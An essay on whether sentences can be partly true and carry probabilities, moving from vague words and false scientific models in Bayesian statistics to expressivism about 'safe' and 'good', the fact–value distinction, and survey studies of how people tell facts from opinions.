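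Chapman thinks it is not enough to say that "water" has a chemical sense and a drinking sense, and that the friend's answer is true in one and false in the other. He argues that a helpful listener needs to know what the questioner wants to do, and that there is no complete list of possible purposes. In his last example, the friend says yes, thinking of some weak lemonade. That may satisfy the questioner, although lemonade is not water in either sense.

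The lemonade example is weaker than the others, since one can call the friend's "yes" false but helpful. The story as a whole shows that people can use the same words to ask many questions. It doesn't show that those questions lack answers, because a clairvoyant could say whether the refrigerator holds a bottle with at least a glass of drinking water in it. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1986) liked the example and thought it posed a problem for the formal methods then used in artificial intelligence. He suggested that a solution might need a formal theory of contexts.

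### From sentences to models

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo used Chapman's story to argue against Bayesianism, the view that an ideal reasoner gives propositions probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. He gave four reasons for thinking that sentences can be partly true:

- Words such as "large" are vague, and fit some things better than others.
- Approximations such as "There is a shop 500 metres from my house" can be roughly right and exactly wrong.
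- Meaning depends on context. "There is water in the refrigerator" is true in some senses and false in others, while "There is air in the refrigerator" is true in almost any sense.
- Some sentences make little or no sense. Denying "There is a tiger in my house" gives a truth, but denying "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" gives more nonsense.

Ngo acknowledged that one scale from 0 to 1 might be too simple for all of these. He also could not say what would make a sentence true to one degree rather than another.

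Ngo's main example concerns the shape of the Earth. It is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, and exactly true that all points on a sphere's surface are the same distance from its centre. Together these imply that every place on the Earth's surface is the same distance from its centre, which sounds absurd because it rules out mountains. Ngo concluded that a sentence's degree of truth does not carry over neatly to what it implies. He proposed describing the spherical model exactly, then judging how well the whole model fits the Earth. It fits much better than a flat model, and it is good enough for astronomy but useless for choosing where to ski.

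The example has a simpler explanation, which doesn't need degrees of truth. Points on the Earth's surface are between about 6,350 and 6,385 km from its centre. If "sphere" means a sphere to within half a per cent, the Earth is a sphere, and it follows that all these distances are equal to within half a per cent, which is true. The conclusion sounds absurd only because "the same distance" suggests a stricter standard than "sphere". The problem goes away if the standard stays the same throughout, as Braun and Sider require.

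Ngo's other arguments for models do not depend on this example. People know more about their friends' characters, or about how liquids flow, than they can put into sentences. A neural network may contain much knowledge about the world, though no single weight can be read as a statement of fact. Physicists know that general relativity conflicts with quantum mechanics, but calling it simply false would be misleading. Ngo later wrote that he should have started with models, because they were his main point, and that most formal theories of fuzzy truth seemed of little use.

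He also argued that Bayesian reasoning works only once someone has thought of all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is true. Meaningness' *Probability theory does not extend logic* similarly argues that probability theory is useful only to someone who already has a model, and that it does not explain where models come from. Most Bayesians could accept that. It means that probability is not the whole of scientific reasoning, but a sentence can have a probability even if nobody can explain how people think of sentences.

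### A hidden variable for meaning

John Wentworth, another AI researcher, replied that a degree of truth throws away the useful information. If someone says the shop is 500 metres away and it is 510, the claim is wrong by 10 metres, and a listener wants to know how many metres of error to expect. He agreed with Ngo that people reason with large models and that the meaning of a sentence depends on them, but thought probability could handle this. In his view, a proposition has meaning only within a probabilistic model, and that model can include a hidden variable for what a speaker means.

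Ngo's counterexample was a friend who says "Humanity will be extinct in 100 years". The friend may never have thought about whether this includes a future in which genetic engineering has turned people into a different species, everyone's mind is running on a computer, or everyone is frozen and waiting to be revived. If so, Ngo said, there is no fact about whether the sentence covers these cases. The friend might give a firm answer about some, have no idea about others, and give different answers about the rest depending on how someone worded the question.

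A listener unsure what a friend means by "extinction" can weigh a narrow meaning, in which everyone dies without descendants, against a wider one that also includes an engineered species replacing us, just as they might weigh the two meanings of "bat". Wentworth accepted that the listener might still be unsure of the meaning after learning the entire physical state of the world, including the friend's brain, and said that the mathematics allows this.

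He compared the meaning to the temperature of an ideal gas. In the standard model, the velocities of the particles follow a bell curve whose spread depends on the temperature. Someone who measures every particle's velocity can estimate the temperature closely but not exactly. With 100 particles, the remaining uncertainty is about 8 per cent, and this imaginary world contains nothing else to measure.

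The comparison doesn't fully answer Ngo's objection. It is clear what uncertainty about the temperature is about, because a better estimate would help to predict the velocity of a new particle. But someone who knew everything about the friend's brain could already predict how the friend would answer any question about extinction. Being half sure of the wide meaning wouldn't help them predict anything else, and no bet on the meaning could be settled. Ngo later said that uncertainty arises within a fixed way of using language, whereas vagueness involves a choice between ways of using it. This is close to MacFarlane's view that calling someone tall is partly a plan for using the word. Wentworth's method still works well for most everyday doubts about meaning, which the speaker could clear up if asked.

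### Models that everyone knows are false

Ngo's remark about general relativity points to a problem that has nothing to do with vague words. Scientists often use models that they know are not exactly true. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018), by the philosopher Olav Vassend, gives the example of a formula for estimating a tropical storm's highest wind speed from its lowest air pressure:

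wind speed = a × (1010 − pressure)ⁿ + error.

The formula rests on physically impossible simplifications, so meteorologists know before collecting any data that no values of a and n will make it exactly right. Linguists who draw family trees of languages are in the same position, because their trees assume that a language splits in an instant and that its branches never influence each other again.

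Once someone fixes a, n and the distribution of errors, the formula meets Jaynes's requirement that a proposition be unambiguous and either true or false. A clairvoyant would simply call it false. Anyone who knows that should give it probability 0. But scientists give such models positive probabilities and compare them with Bayes' rule, which for two models A and B says

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

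If P(A) and P(B) are both 0, the last fraction is 0/0 and no data can favour either model. Some psychologists have suggested using only the odds between models and regarding the models as neither true nor false. Vassend objects that odds of 5 to 1 are just as hard to interpret if neither model can be true.

### The closest of the models compared

Vassend suggests reading a model's probability as the probability that, of the models being compared, it is the closest to the truth. Even if all of them are false, one can be closer than the others. He doesn't think scientists can replace each model with the proposition that it is the closest. If a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.3, three tosses in ten should come up heads on average. But if 0.3 is only the closest to the true chance among the values considered, it is unclear how often to expect heads, so there is no clear likelihood to use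 in Bayes' rule. He therefore keeps the original models and changes what it means to give one of them a probability.

Which model is closest to the truth also depends on how we measure closeness. Suppose engineers designing a building to survive storms use a straight line to approximate the true curve relating pressure and wind speed. They want the largest error to be as small as possible. Vassend shows that, by this standard, very steep lines can be ruled out if wind speed is known to change only gradually with pressure. If a line were judged by its smallest error, steep lines would do well because they are likely to cross the true curve somewhere. Few people would want to use this second standard, but it shows that the choice of standard can reverse a judgement about which line is probably closest.

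An example with coins casts doubt on whether Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is the closest to the truth. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) compare two equally wrong models of a fair coin, one with a 0.4 chance of heads and the other with 0.6. The models start with equal probabilities. If a thousand tosses give 490 heads, the odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, in favour of the 0.4 model. One of the two models ends up with a probability above 0.99 in about 73 per cent of runs of a thousand tosses, and in over 99 per cent of runs of a million.

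If a fair coin is modelled as having a 0.42 or a 0.6 chance of heads, the 0.42 model is closer to the truth, and its probability approaches 1 as the tosses accumulate. But after a thousand tosses, the 0.6 model gets a probability above 0.99 in 14.8 per cent of runs. With 517 heads, for example, its probability is 0.993. Someone who began by treating every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely would, after the same 517 heads, give a probability of only about 0.67 that the true chance is nearer to 0.6 than to 0.42.

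The direct method works for the coin because the true chance must be between 0 and 1, but meteorologists have no complete list of possible relationships between pressure and wind speed. Yang and Zhu think the same overconfidence affects biologists' family trees of species. The first Bayesian calculation of such trees used 739 positions in the DNA of five apes and gave one tree a probability of 0.9999. Most of these probabilities are 100 per cent, so many biologists now print only the lower ones.

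Other statisticians interpret a model's probability more modestly. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) treats it as the probability that the model is the most useful of those considered, and warns that a value close to 1 may only mean that the model "seems less useless than the rest". But this interpretation needs a standard of usefulness, and if that standard is closeness to the true chance, the coin test is just as much of a problem for it.

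### Supposing that one of the models is true

Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, reads a model's probability as the degree of belief a person would have in it on the supposition that one of the models is correct, not as an actual degree of belief. This fits the coin example, where 517 heads would make 0.6 almost certain if the chance of heads had to be 0.42 or 0.6. Nobody has to believe that the chance really is one of these, or bet on it.

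The drawback is that a hypothetical degree of belief is not an expectation about the real world. Sprenger compares a statistical model with an engineer's calculation of a cannonball's path that leaves out air resistance. The engineer uses the calculation but corrects it from experience. Sprenger thinks economists should treat a model's growth forecast the same way, but he doesn't offer a general rule for making the correction.

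Vassend argues that the "closest" and "suppose" readings are two versions of the same idea, because a ranking of models by closeness to the truth can be turned into a ranking of imaginary worlds by closeness to ours. Niiniluoto, in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022), thinks this is basically right but the technical details need correcting. The two readings can still give different answers, as with the coin. In Vassend's version of supposing, we consider which model would be true in the closest world where one of them is, which gives 0.67. Sprenger's version discards every possibility except the two models and gives 0.993. Vassend says that someone who adopts his reading may also have to replace Bayes' rule.

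Gelman and Shalizi, in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), do not think Bayesian methods are generally useful for finding the probability that a model is true. They point out that details with almost no effect on a model's estimates can greatly affect its probability. For example, suppose one version of a model allows a drug's effect to be anything from −10 to 10, and another allows anything from −1,000 to 1,000. With plenty of data, both versions give nearly the same estimate of the effect. But the wider version spreads its starting probability over a range a hundred times as large, so its odds relative to a rival model are about a hundred times lower.

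### Accurate enough

Someone who uses a model usually wants to know whether it is good enough, and even the best model in a set may not be. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (2010) describes Goutis and Robert's method for assessing this. The statistician chooses a distance and calculates the probability that the model is within that distance of the truth.

"The model is accurate enough" is vague, however, in the same way as "Anna is tall". Suppose a coin lands heads 490 times in a thousand tosses, and every chance of heads was equally likely beforehand. The probability that the coin's chance of heads is within 0.01 of one half is 0.40. It is 0.71 for a margin of 0.02 and 0.99 for a margin of 0.05. A statistician who called the coin "probably close enough to fair" without naming a margin could have any of these margins in mind.

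Vassend (2016), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, argues that it is hard to fit approximate truth into Bayesian statistics, but that the idea of one hypothesis being closer to the truth than another can be made to fit. One difficulty is that a chance of 0.49 and a chance of 0.50 can both be accurate enough, so their probabilities of being accurate enough can add up to more than 1, which the probabilities of rival hypotheses in Bayes' rule cannot.

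Scoring claims by their degree of accuracy avoids the need for a cut-off. In *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, Romero (2026) scores a claim by the size of its error relative to a chosen scale. This score is separate from both probability and vagueness, so a claim can have an exact meaning and still be only partly accurate. For compound claims, Romero averages the scores of all the parts at once. An earlier theory averaged them two at a time, so the order mattered. With scores of 1, 1 and 0, combining the first two and then the third gives 0.5, while combining the last two and then the first gives 0.75. Romero's method gives 2/3 in any order.

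We still have to choose the scale. If a shop is 510 metres away and someone says 500, the error is 10 metres. Dividing the error by 100 metres and subtracting the result from 1 gives an accuracy of 0.9, while dividing it by a kilometre gives 0.99. Romero accepts that there is no unique way to choose the scale or to weight claims by importance.

Sometimes the purpose supplies a cut-off. If a building can withstand winds of 70 metres per second and the formula gives a maximum of 60, the formula is accurate enough as long as it is no more than 10 too low. The claim that it is within that limit for this storm can have an ordinary probability. Austin's general has no comparable limit for the shape of France. He may be content with a hexagon for planning a campaign but want a better map for placing guns on the border, and there may be no exact point at which the hexagon stops being good enough.

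## Whether "safe", "good" and "effective" state facts

A building's strength can determine how much error is acceptable in a storm model, but words that praise or recommend seldom come with such a limit. Suppose someone says that a new migraine pill is safe. Based on trials, doctors give a probability of 0.2 that it causes serious reactions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients, 0.5 that the rate is between 1 and 5 in 10,000, and 0.3 that it is higher. Some of them would call the pill safe only if the rate is below 1 in 10,000, while others would accept anything up to 5 in 10,000. The probability that the pill is safe is therefore 0.2 by the strict standard and 0.7 by the lenient one.

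So far this seems similar to the case of Anna's height. But someone who calls the pill safe is also telling people that they may accept its risk, and philosophers disagree about whether that part of the remark can be true or false, or have a probability.

### Attitude, standard or fact

The English philosopher A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that ethical words add nothing to the factual content of a sentence. In his view, someone who tells a thief "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only the fact that the thief stole it. The word "wrongly" shows the speaker's disapproval, as a tone of horror would. "Stealing money is wrong" states no fact, so it is neither true nor false.

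The American philosopher Charles Stevenson developed a similar view in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) and *Ethics and Language* (1944). He analysed "This is good" as meaning roughly "I approve of this; do so as well", and he allowed that such words can also have a descriptive meaning, which varies with the speaker. Philosophers call such views non-cognitivist, and those that stress the attitudes speakers express are called expressivist.

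On this analysis, the strict doctor's remark about the pill combines a factual claim, that fewer than 1 patient in 10,000 will have a serious reaction, with an expression of approval. Only the factual claim has a probability, which is 0.2, although an onlooker could also assign a probability to whether the doctor approves. Suppose a larger trial then shows that the rate is exactly 3 in 10,000. The strict doctor says that the pill isn't safe and the lenient doctor says that it is, even though they agree on every fact about the pill. Stevenson would call this a disagreement in attitude.

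On a standard-relative view, "This drug is safe" is incomplete without a standard, just as "It is raining" is incomplete without a place. Given a standard, the sentence expresses an ordinary proposition, with probability 0.2 by the strict limit and 0.7 by the lenient one. There is no further question of how probable it is that the pill is simply safe. This view suits a regulator with published limits, but it has trouble when people are arguing about the limit itself. Suppose one doctor calls a pill with a rate of 3 in 10,000 safe and the other calls it unsafe. If each means "by my limit", both are right and they don't contradict each other. Yet they will go on arguing, because the clinic must either stock the pill or not.

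The view also restricts what a person can doubt. Under it, a doctor who knows both the reaction rate and her own limit has nothing left to be unsure of, but doctors do wonder whether their limits are right. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects similarly to reading "ought" as "best by our actual shared preferences", because that reading leaves no room for moral uncertainty. A defender can reply that the doctor is checking her limit against some deeper standard, such as the welfare of patients, and hasn't yet worked out what it implies. This explains many such doubts, but not doubt about the deepest standard.

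Realists hold that there is a fact about how much risk is acceptable, and that doctors can be mistaken about it. A doctor can then be unsure of the right limit just as she is unsure of the rate. Suppose she gives 0.4 to the strict limit being right and 0.6 to the lenient one, and treats this question as independent of the rate. Her probability that the pill is safe is

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.5.

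The arithmetic is the same as Cheeseman's for "tall", but the doctor is unsure what risk people ought to accept, rather than what speakers mean, so a survey of usage wouldn't settle her doubt. One chapter of *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies this to decisions under the name "maximizing expected choiceworthiness", which means rating how good each option is according to each moral view and weighting the ratings by one's credence in those views.

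The weak point is the source of the 0.4. A new trial would change the 0.2 and the 0.7, but it is hard to name an observation that should change the 0.4. Realists usually answer that arguments can change it, such as the point that the doctor already prescribes painkillers with a higher rate of serious reactions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* lists two ways of denying that moral properties exist, non-cognitivism and the error theory. On the error theory, moral claims are meant to state facts, but there are no moral facts. An error theorist would give probability 0 both to the claim that the pill's risk is morally acceptable and to the claim that it is morally unacceptable. The factual claims would keep their probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7.

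### "Safe" in an "if" clause

Ayer's account works best for a doctor who asserts that the pill is safe. People also use the word without approving of anything, as in this argument:

- If this drug is safe, the clinic may give it to children.
- This drug is safe.
- So the clinic may give it to children.

A doctor who thinks the pill is dangerous can accept the opening premise, because "safe" in an "if" clause expresses no approval of the pill. But if the word serves to express approval in the next line, its meaning changes between the two lines, and the argument is invalid, as it would be if "bat" meant a baseball bat in one line and the animal in the next. Yet the argument is plainly valid. Peter Geach, a British philosopher, pressed this objection, known as the Frege–Geach problem, in the 1960s. He credited Frege with the observation that a thought remains the same when it occurs in a longer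 sentence without being asserted. Faraci, in *On Leaving Room for Doubt*, describes the problem as the central objection to expressivism in the literature.

Let S be the claim "This drug is safe." The probability axioms imply that P(S) + P(not S) = 1, which makes sense only if "This drug is not safe" denies exactly what S asserts.

Expressivists have trouble accounting for even the word "not", as Bykvist and Olson (2012) explain in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*. If Jon thinks that murdering is wrong, an expressivist can say that he has a negative attitude to murdering, such as disapproval. If he thinks that murdering is *not* wrong, the expressivist must say he has some other attitude, perhaps tolerance. Believing that it is raining and believing that it isn't are inconsistent because of their contents. But disapproval and tolerance are two attitudes to the same act,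 so what they are about doesn't explain why a person can't consistently hold both.

To repair this, the philosopher Mark Schroeder proposes that thinking that murder is wrong is being *for* blaming people for murder, and thinking that it isn't wrong is being *for* not blaming them. The attitude is the same in both cases, but the contents contradict each other.

Gibbard's approach, which MacFarlane borrowed for "tall", pairs each possible state of the world w with a complete set of norms n, including a limit on acceptable risk. The content of "This drug is safe" is then

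{(w, n) : the rate of serious reactions in w is within the limit set by n}.

"Not safe" picks out every pair that "safe" does not. The argument about the clinic is valid because every pair that fits both premises also fits the conclusion. The mathematics is sound, and we can spread probabilities over the pairs just as the realist spreads them over rates and limits. A critic can still ask why two people with different norms count as contradicting each other, when they might merely differ, as people with different favourite foods do.

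Faraci quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who suspects that even if God assured everyone that the problem could be neatly solved, few opponents of expressivism would change sides, because their deeper worry is about objectivity.

### Being more or less sure

People are surer of some evaluations than of others. In 2002 the moral philosopher Michael Smith, who is not the Nicholas Smith who defends degrees of truth, turned this into an argument against non-cognitivism. His paper, *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, starts from three ways in which evaluative judgements vary:

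- **Certitude** is how confident a person is in the judgement.
- **Robustness** is how well that confidence would survive new information.
- **Importance** is how much the person thinks is at stake.

Certitude and importance can vary separately. A doctor may be sure that a misleading label is slightly wrong, and suspect, without being sure, that testing drugs on prisoners is gravely wrong even with their consent. Smith argues that desires vary in only two ways, strength and stability over time. If stability corresponds to robustness, then strength would have to represent both certitude and importance, which a single quantity can't do when the two vary separately.

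Confidence and importance play different roles in decisions. Suppose the doctor is 90 per cent sure of a wrong that matters to degree 1, and 10 per cent sure of another that matters to degree 20. Multiplying confidence by importance gives 0.9 for the first and 2 for the second, so the second should weigh more with her. If the second mattered only to degree 5, its product would be 0.5 and the first should weigh more. A single measure of strength would give only the product, without showing whether it came from great confidence or great importance.

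Smith considers whether desires about desires could supply the missing structure. Perhaps a person who values something wants to want it. The strength of the outer desire would then be certitude, and the strength of the inner one would be importance. Lenman's *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (2003) reports Smith's reply that the two labels could just as well be swapped. Smith adds that the person really has only the outer desires, so the stronger of them would always prevail, and great confidence about something trivial would always outweigh a faint suspicion of something terrible.

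Lenman himself answers that evaluative judgements rest on beliefs about an improved version of oneself, for example one who is cleverer and knows all the facts. Certitude is one's confidence that this improved self would want something, and importance is how strongly that self would want it. Lenman is quite sure that an improved Lenman would want him to give up smoking, but has no idea whether the improved Lenman would want him to marry. The account remains non-cognitivist because calling the imagined changes "improvements" expresses a desire to be guided by them.

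On this view, doubt about whether the pill is safe is doubt about whether a better-informed doctor would approve of it, which can have an ordinary probability. But that probability may not be someone's credence that the pill is safe. Ridge (2018) objects in *Normative certitude for expressivists* that confidence in this sense is how likely someone thinks a judgement is to survive further inquiry, whereas credence is closer to a willingness to rely on the judgement when something is at stake. People who never think about their improved selves are still more sure of some evaluations than of others.

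Andrew Sepielli (2012) supplied the two separate quantities Smith asked for by adding degrees to Schroeder's extra layer. How strongly a person is for blaming is certitude, and the severity of the blame is importance. Someone who is strongly for blaming tax evaders mildly is sure that evasion is a minor wrong, while someone who is weakly for blaming meat-eaters severely suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major one.

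Bykvist and Olson raise several objections to it:

- A person who becomes depressed may be less strongly for anything. On Sepielli's account she would become less certain that charity work is right, although depression doesn't make anybody less certain that 2 + 2 = 4.
- A demon might threaten to torture a man's family unless he is for praising some practice. He would then have a strong reason to be for it, but no reason to think it right.
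- People can be surer of a sum than of a moral theory. It is unclear how to compare the strength of a belief with the strength of an attitude of another kind, even if both run from 0 to 1.

Their most telling objection for probability is that belief has a maximum, degree 1, while wanting has none, since we can always imagine wanting something more. Sepielli copies the axiom P(Ω) = 1 and gives degree 1 to being for something that is bound to happen, such as blaming or not blaming. So anyone who is less than fully for blaming must be *more* for "blaming or not blaming" than for blaming. Bykvist and Olson compare this with wanting to be happy or not happy more than one wants to be happy, which is absurd. The same pattern makes sense for belief, because everyone should be surer that it will rain or not rain than that it will rain.

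Schroeder suggested treating all belief as a kind of "being for", so that believing something is being for proceeding as if it were true. This would make the comparison with arithmetic possible, but it would imply that depression also weakens a person's belief that 2 + 2 = 4.

Even if an attitude has a natural maximum, there must still be a reason for it to satisfy the addition rule. In *Expressivism, Normative Uncertainty, and Arguments for Probabilism* (2019), Julia Staffel asks whether expressivists can adapt the standard arguments for the probability axioms, such as the Dutch book argument, to graded attitudes that are not beliefs. The obstacle is that a bet on "This drug is safe" has no clear payout if nothing counts as winning it, just as a bet on "Anna is tall" has no clear payout if Anna is borderline.

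John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder (2016) compare doubt about basic evaluations with the hesitation people feel over borderline cases of a vague word. Ridge, drawing on Schiffer's distinction between uncertainty and ambivalence, objects that people agonise over whether to tell a friend that his wife is unfaithful but not over whether to call a thinning man bald. Bykvist and Olson (2017) argue that part of Eriksson and Francén Olinder's proposal fails for the same reasons as earlier ones and that the rest has unacceptable implications.

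Ridge's objection works well for moral dilemmas but less well for the pill. When the rate is known to be 3 in 10,000, a regulator may hesitate partly because "safe" has no sharp limit and partly because children will take the pill if she approves it. She agonises over the approval, which she would have to decide on even if she removed the word "safe" from the form. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* looks for an answer to Smith in the same area, starting from Spinoza's remark that wavering between two emotions is like being in doubt.

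*Quasi-realism and normative certitude* records that critics have found fault with all these replies up to 2016. Ridge blames the way Smith set up the question. Everyone was looking for an extra feature inside the attitude, but even credence in ordinary matters shows in the risks a person would take, not in a feature of that sort. Someone who crosses the road when the cars have a red light is betting her life that the drivers will stop, and we can judge her confidence by what she would risk.

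Ridge earlier tried to measure certitude by strength of motivation, but gave the idea up after objections from Bykvist and Olson. On that theory, a man who fell in love would become less sure of all his moral judgements, because his other desires would be weaker by comparison.

The betting account works for an evaluation only if someone thinks that an outcome she cares about depends on whether the evaluation is true. Believers in karma or an afterlife think this, and so does anyone who wants to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose a regulator thinks approving an unsafe pill is ten times as bad as rejecting a safe one. If p is her probability that the pill is safe, approving it has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p) and rejecting it has an expected loss of p. She should approve only if p is greater than 10/11, so if she is just willing to approve, we can infer that her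 credence is about 0.91.

Ridge adds the condition that the regulator must care about avoiding an *unsafe* pill under that description. If she cares only about keeping serious reactions below 1 in 10,000, her choices reveal her probability for that factual claim, not her probability that the pill is safe.

Ridge addresses quasi-realists, expressivists who think they can explain why we can properly call evaluations true, believe them and doubt them. He concludes that if they can solve the Frege–Geach problem, they can say whatever a realist says about credence. He admits that the betting account of credence has its own faults, since how much a person would stake on one claim depends on her credences in many others, but realists face them too.

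This seems right, and it removes much of the practical difference between the view and realism. A quasi-realist regulator can assign "This drug is safe" a probability of 0.5, as a realist would, and reason with it in the same way. Beddor's *Fallibility for Expressivists* similarly takes "Lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" to express moral uncertainty. Ayer saw no role for certainty in ethics, and Ridge says that an emotivist who wanted to account for it could offer only a hopeless bet on whether our feelings will last.

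### Anaemia, cruelty and the cost of a death

Scientists use evaluative words every day without settling any of this. Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, argued in *The Structure of Science* (1961) that they can do so because such words have two uses. A physiologist who counts far fewer red cells than normal in an animal's blood may judge that the animal has anaemia. Nagel calls this a *characterising* judgement, a judgement of how far a case fits a recognised type. It may need skill, because normal counts vary and "anaemia" has no perfectly sharp limit. The physiologist may also judge that anaemia is bad because it makes an animal less able to maintain itself, which Nagel calls an *appraising* judgement. Making the first judgement doesn't logically commit the physiologist to the second.

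Characterising judgements can have probabilities. The World Health Organization counts an adult man as anaemic if he has less than 130 grams of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, per litre of blood. A doctor waiting for a man's blood test can estimate the probability that he is below that limit. Similarly, "This drug is safe" is a characterising judgement if it means that the drug meets an agreed limit, but an appraising one if it means that the risk is worth taking.

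Somebody still has to choose the limit. One way is to set it so that the lowest few per cent of healthy people fall below it, which means deciding who counts as healthy. But Nagel's argument requires only that we can tell the two judgements apart once the limit is chosen, and for anaemia we usually can.

Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that we can't separate the factual and evaluative meanings of many words. His main example is "cruel". A parent who asks what a teacher is like and hears that he is very cruel has learned a fact about him and heard a criticism of him in one word. A historian can also use the word to explain events, by writing that a ruler's cruelty provoked rebellions.

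A defender of the division between facts and values will try to split "cruel" into a description, such as "causing deep suffering", and a condemnation. Putnam replies that the description alone picks out the wrong cases. Surgeons caused terrible pain before there were anaesthetics, but most of them weren't cruel. Someone who deliberately led a gifted young person to waste a great talent could be cruel without causing any obvious pain. To apply the word to new cases, a person has to see what its users object to.

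"Safe" works the same way. Suppose a cancer drug and a cure for baldness each kill one patient in a thousand. Doctors may well call the cancer drug acceptably safe and the baldness drug dangerous, because they weigh the harm against what the patient stands to gain. No single rate of harm therefore separates the drugs they call safe from those they call dangerous.

This is a strong objection to the claim that every evaluative word has a factual core that people could find without understanding the word's point. But people can set an exact factual standard for a given purpose. A committee can decide that a migraine pill may cause at most 5 serious reactions per 10,000 patients, and anyone can then check the pill against that figure without sharing the committee's values. Putnam's point still applies to the choice of figure, which the committee could not have made by looking at reaction rates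 alone.

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls a hypothesis *mixed* if it asserts a causal or statistical connection and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. "Unemployment lowers well-being" is a mixed claim. Researchers can test it with surveys and statistics, but they must first decide whether well-being is pleasure, satisfaction with one's life or something else, and that decision is partly a judgement about what makes a life go well.

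Many claims that a drug is "effective" are mixed. Imagine a trial of a heart drug in which 10,000 patients take the drug and 10,000 take a dummy pill:

| | Drug | Dummy pill |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 120 | 100 |
| Hospital admissions | 300 | 400 |
| Total, counting a death as one admission | 420 | 500 |
| Total, counting a death as ten admissions | 1,500 | 1,400 |

The drug reduces bad outcomes by 16 per cent if a death counts the same as a hospital admission, but increases them by 7 per cent if a death counts as ten admissions. Both calculations are correct, and a larger trial would not show how many admissions are as bad as a death. Whether the drug "reduces harm" therefore depends on the weight given to a death as well as on what happens to the patients.

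Once the researchers state the weight, the claim has an ordinary probability, and a reader who prefers another weight can work out the probability using that one. If "effective" leaves the weight unstated, two readers could agree on the probability and be misled in opposite directions. Alexandrova accepts mixed claims, since a science of well-being has to assume something about what well-being is. She asks scientists to make their value judgements explicit, check whether these are controversial, and consult the people the research concerns.

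### What people call facts and opinions

Many schools and news organisations teach a simpler division, in which a statement is either factual or an opinion. Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*, tested how well Americans apply it. The Pew Research Center asked 5,035 adults to classify each statement in a list as factual, whether or not they thought it accurate, or as an opinion, whether or not they agreed with it. Pew counted a statement as factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it. Five of the statements were factual by this test, five were opinions, and two were "borderline".

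Of those questioned, 26 per cent classified all five factual statements correctly, and 72 per cent classified at least three correctly. For the five opinions, the figures were 35 and 78 per cent. Someone guessing would get at least three right half the time and all five about 3 per cent of the time.

| Statement | Pew's label | Called it factual | Called it an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Barack Obama was born in the United States | Factual | 77% | 22% |
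| Illegal immigrants have some rights under the Constitution | Factual | 54% | 44% |
| Abortion should be legal in most cases | Opinion | 18% | 80% |
| A $15 minimum wage is essential for the health of the economy | Opinion | 26% | 73% |

Political loyalty affected the answers. For the statement about Obama's birthplace, 89 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans answered "factual". For the statement about the minimum wage, the figures were 37 and 17 per cent.

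The minimum-wage statement is similar in form to "This drug is safe". If a healthy economy were defined by, for example, jobs and incomes, economists could look for evidence that the increase is essential to it. Alexandrova would probably call the statement a mixed claim. The survey scored "factual" as the wrong answer, but people who chose it may have had such a definition in mind.

Pew's test also groups different faults together, as its borderline statements show. One was that voter fraud "has undermined the results of our elections", which 66 per cent called an opinion. Mitchell and colleagues attributed its doubtful status to the vagueness of "undermined". The other was that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism, which 74 per cent called an opinion. They thought this could not be proved because nobody yet knows what such a policy would do. But a prediction can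 be exact even if nobody can prove it yet. Forecasters give a probability that it will rain in London next Tuesday, though nobody can prove today that it will. By Pew's test, Jaynes's claim that Beethoven and Berlioz never met would also be doubtful, because the evidence is lost.

Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, put ten of Pew's statements and two new ones to 2,500 Americans in 2019. The average score was 59.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Six or fewer of the twelve answers were right for 45.7 per cent of people, compared with about 61 per cent if everyone had guessed, so the public did only slightly better than chance. They divided the responses into accurate answers (26.9 per cent, after allowing for lucky guesses), errors that favoured the respondent's own party (28.5 per cent) and other errors (44.6 per cent). Political knowledge and education reduced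 the other errors but made little difference to the partisan ones.

One of the new statements was that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old. Evidence disproves this, so by the definition it is a factual statement, but only 26 per cent classified it as one. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many people thought anyone who says this is wrong but entitled to an opinion.

They also now think one of Pew's factual statements is borderline. It said that the Islamic State group lost "a significant portion" of its territory in Iraq and Syria in 2017, and a critic had pointed out that "significant" is subjective. They kept it as factual because the group had lost 95 per cent of its territory by the end of that year. Braun and Sider would approve of this reasoning, since a loss that large is significant on any reasonable sharpening. If the group had lost 12 per cent, it would have been unclear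 whether the statement was true.

Some of the wrong answers were probably insincere. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair ran four survey experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel in 2021 and 2022. Some participants had to classify statements straight away, while others could first say whether they agreed with each statement or thought it accurate. Letting people do this first narrowed the gap between political camps in all four experiments, significantly in three. The researchers estimate that people's wish to make a political point inflates the gap by 50 to 60 per cent in the United States and about 30 per cent in Israel. The answers did not become more accurate, because some people had been hiding that they knew the right answer and others had been giving it by accident.

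These surveys suggest that people often say "That's just your opinion" to mean "I disagree", and the surveys are poor evidence about which sentences can be true.

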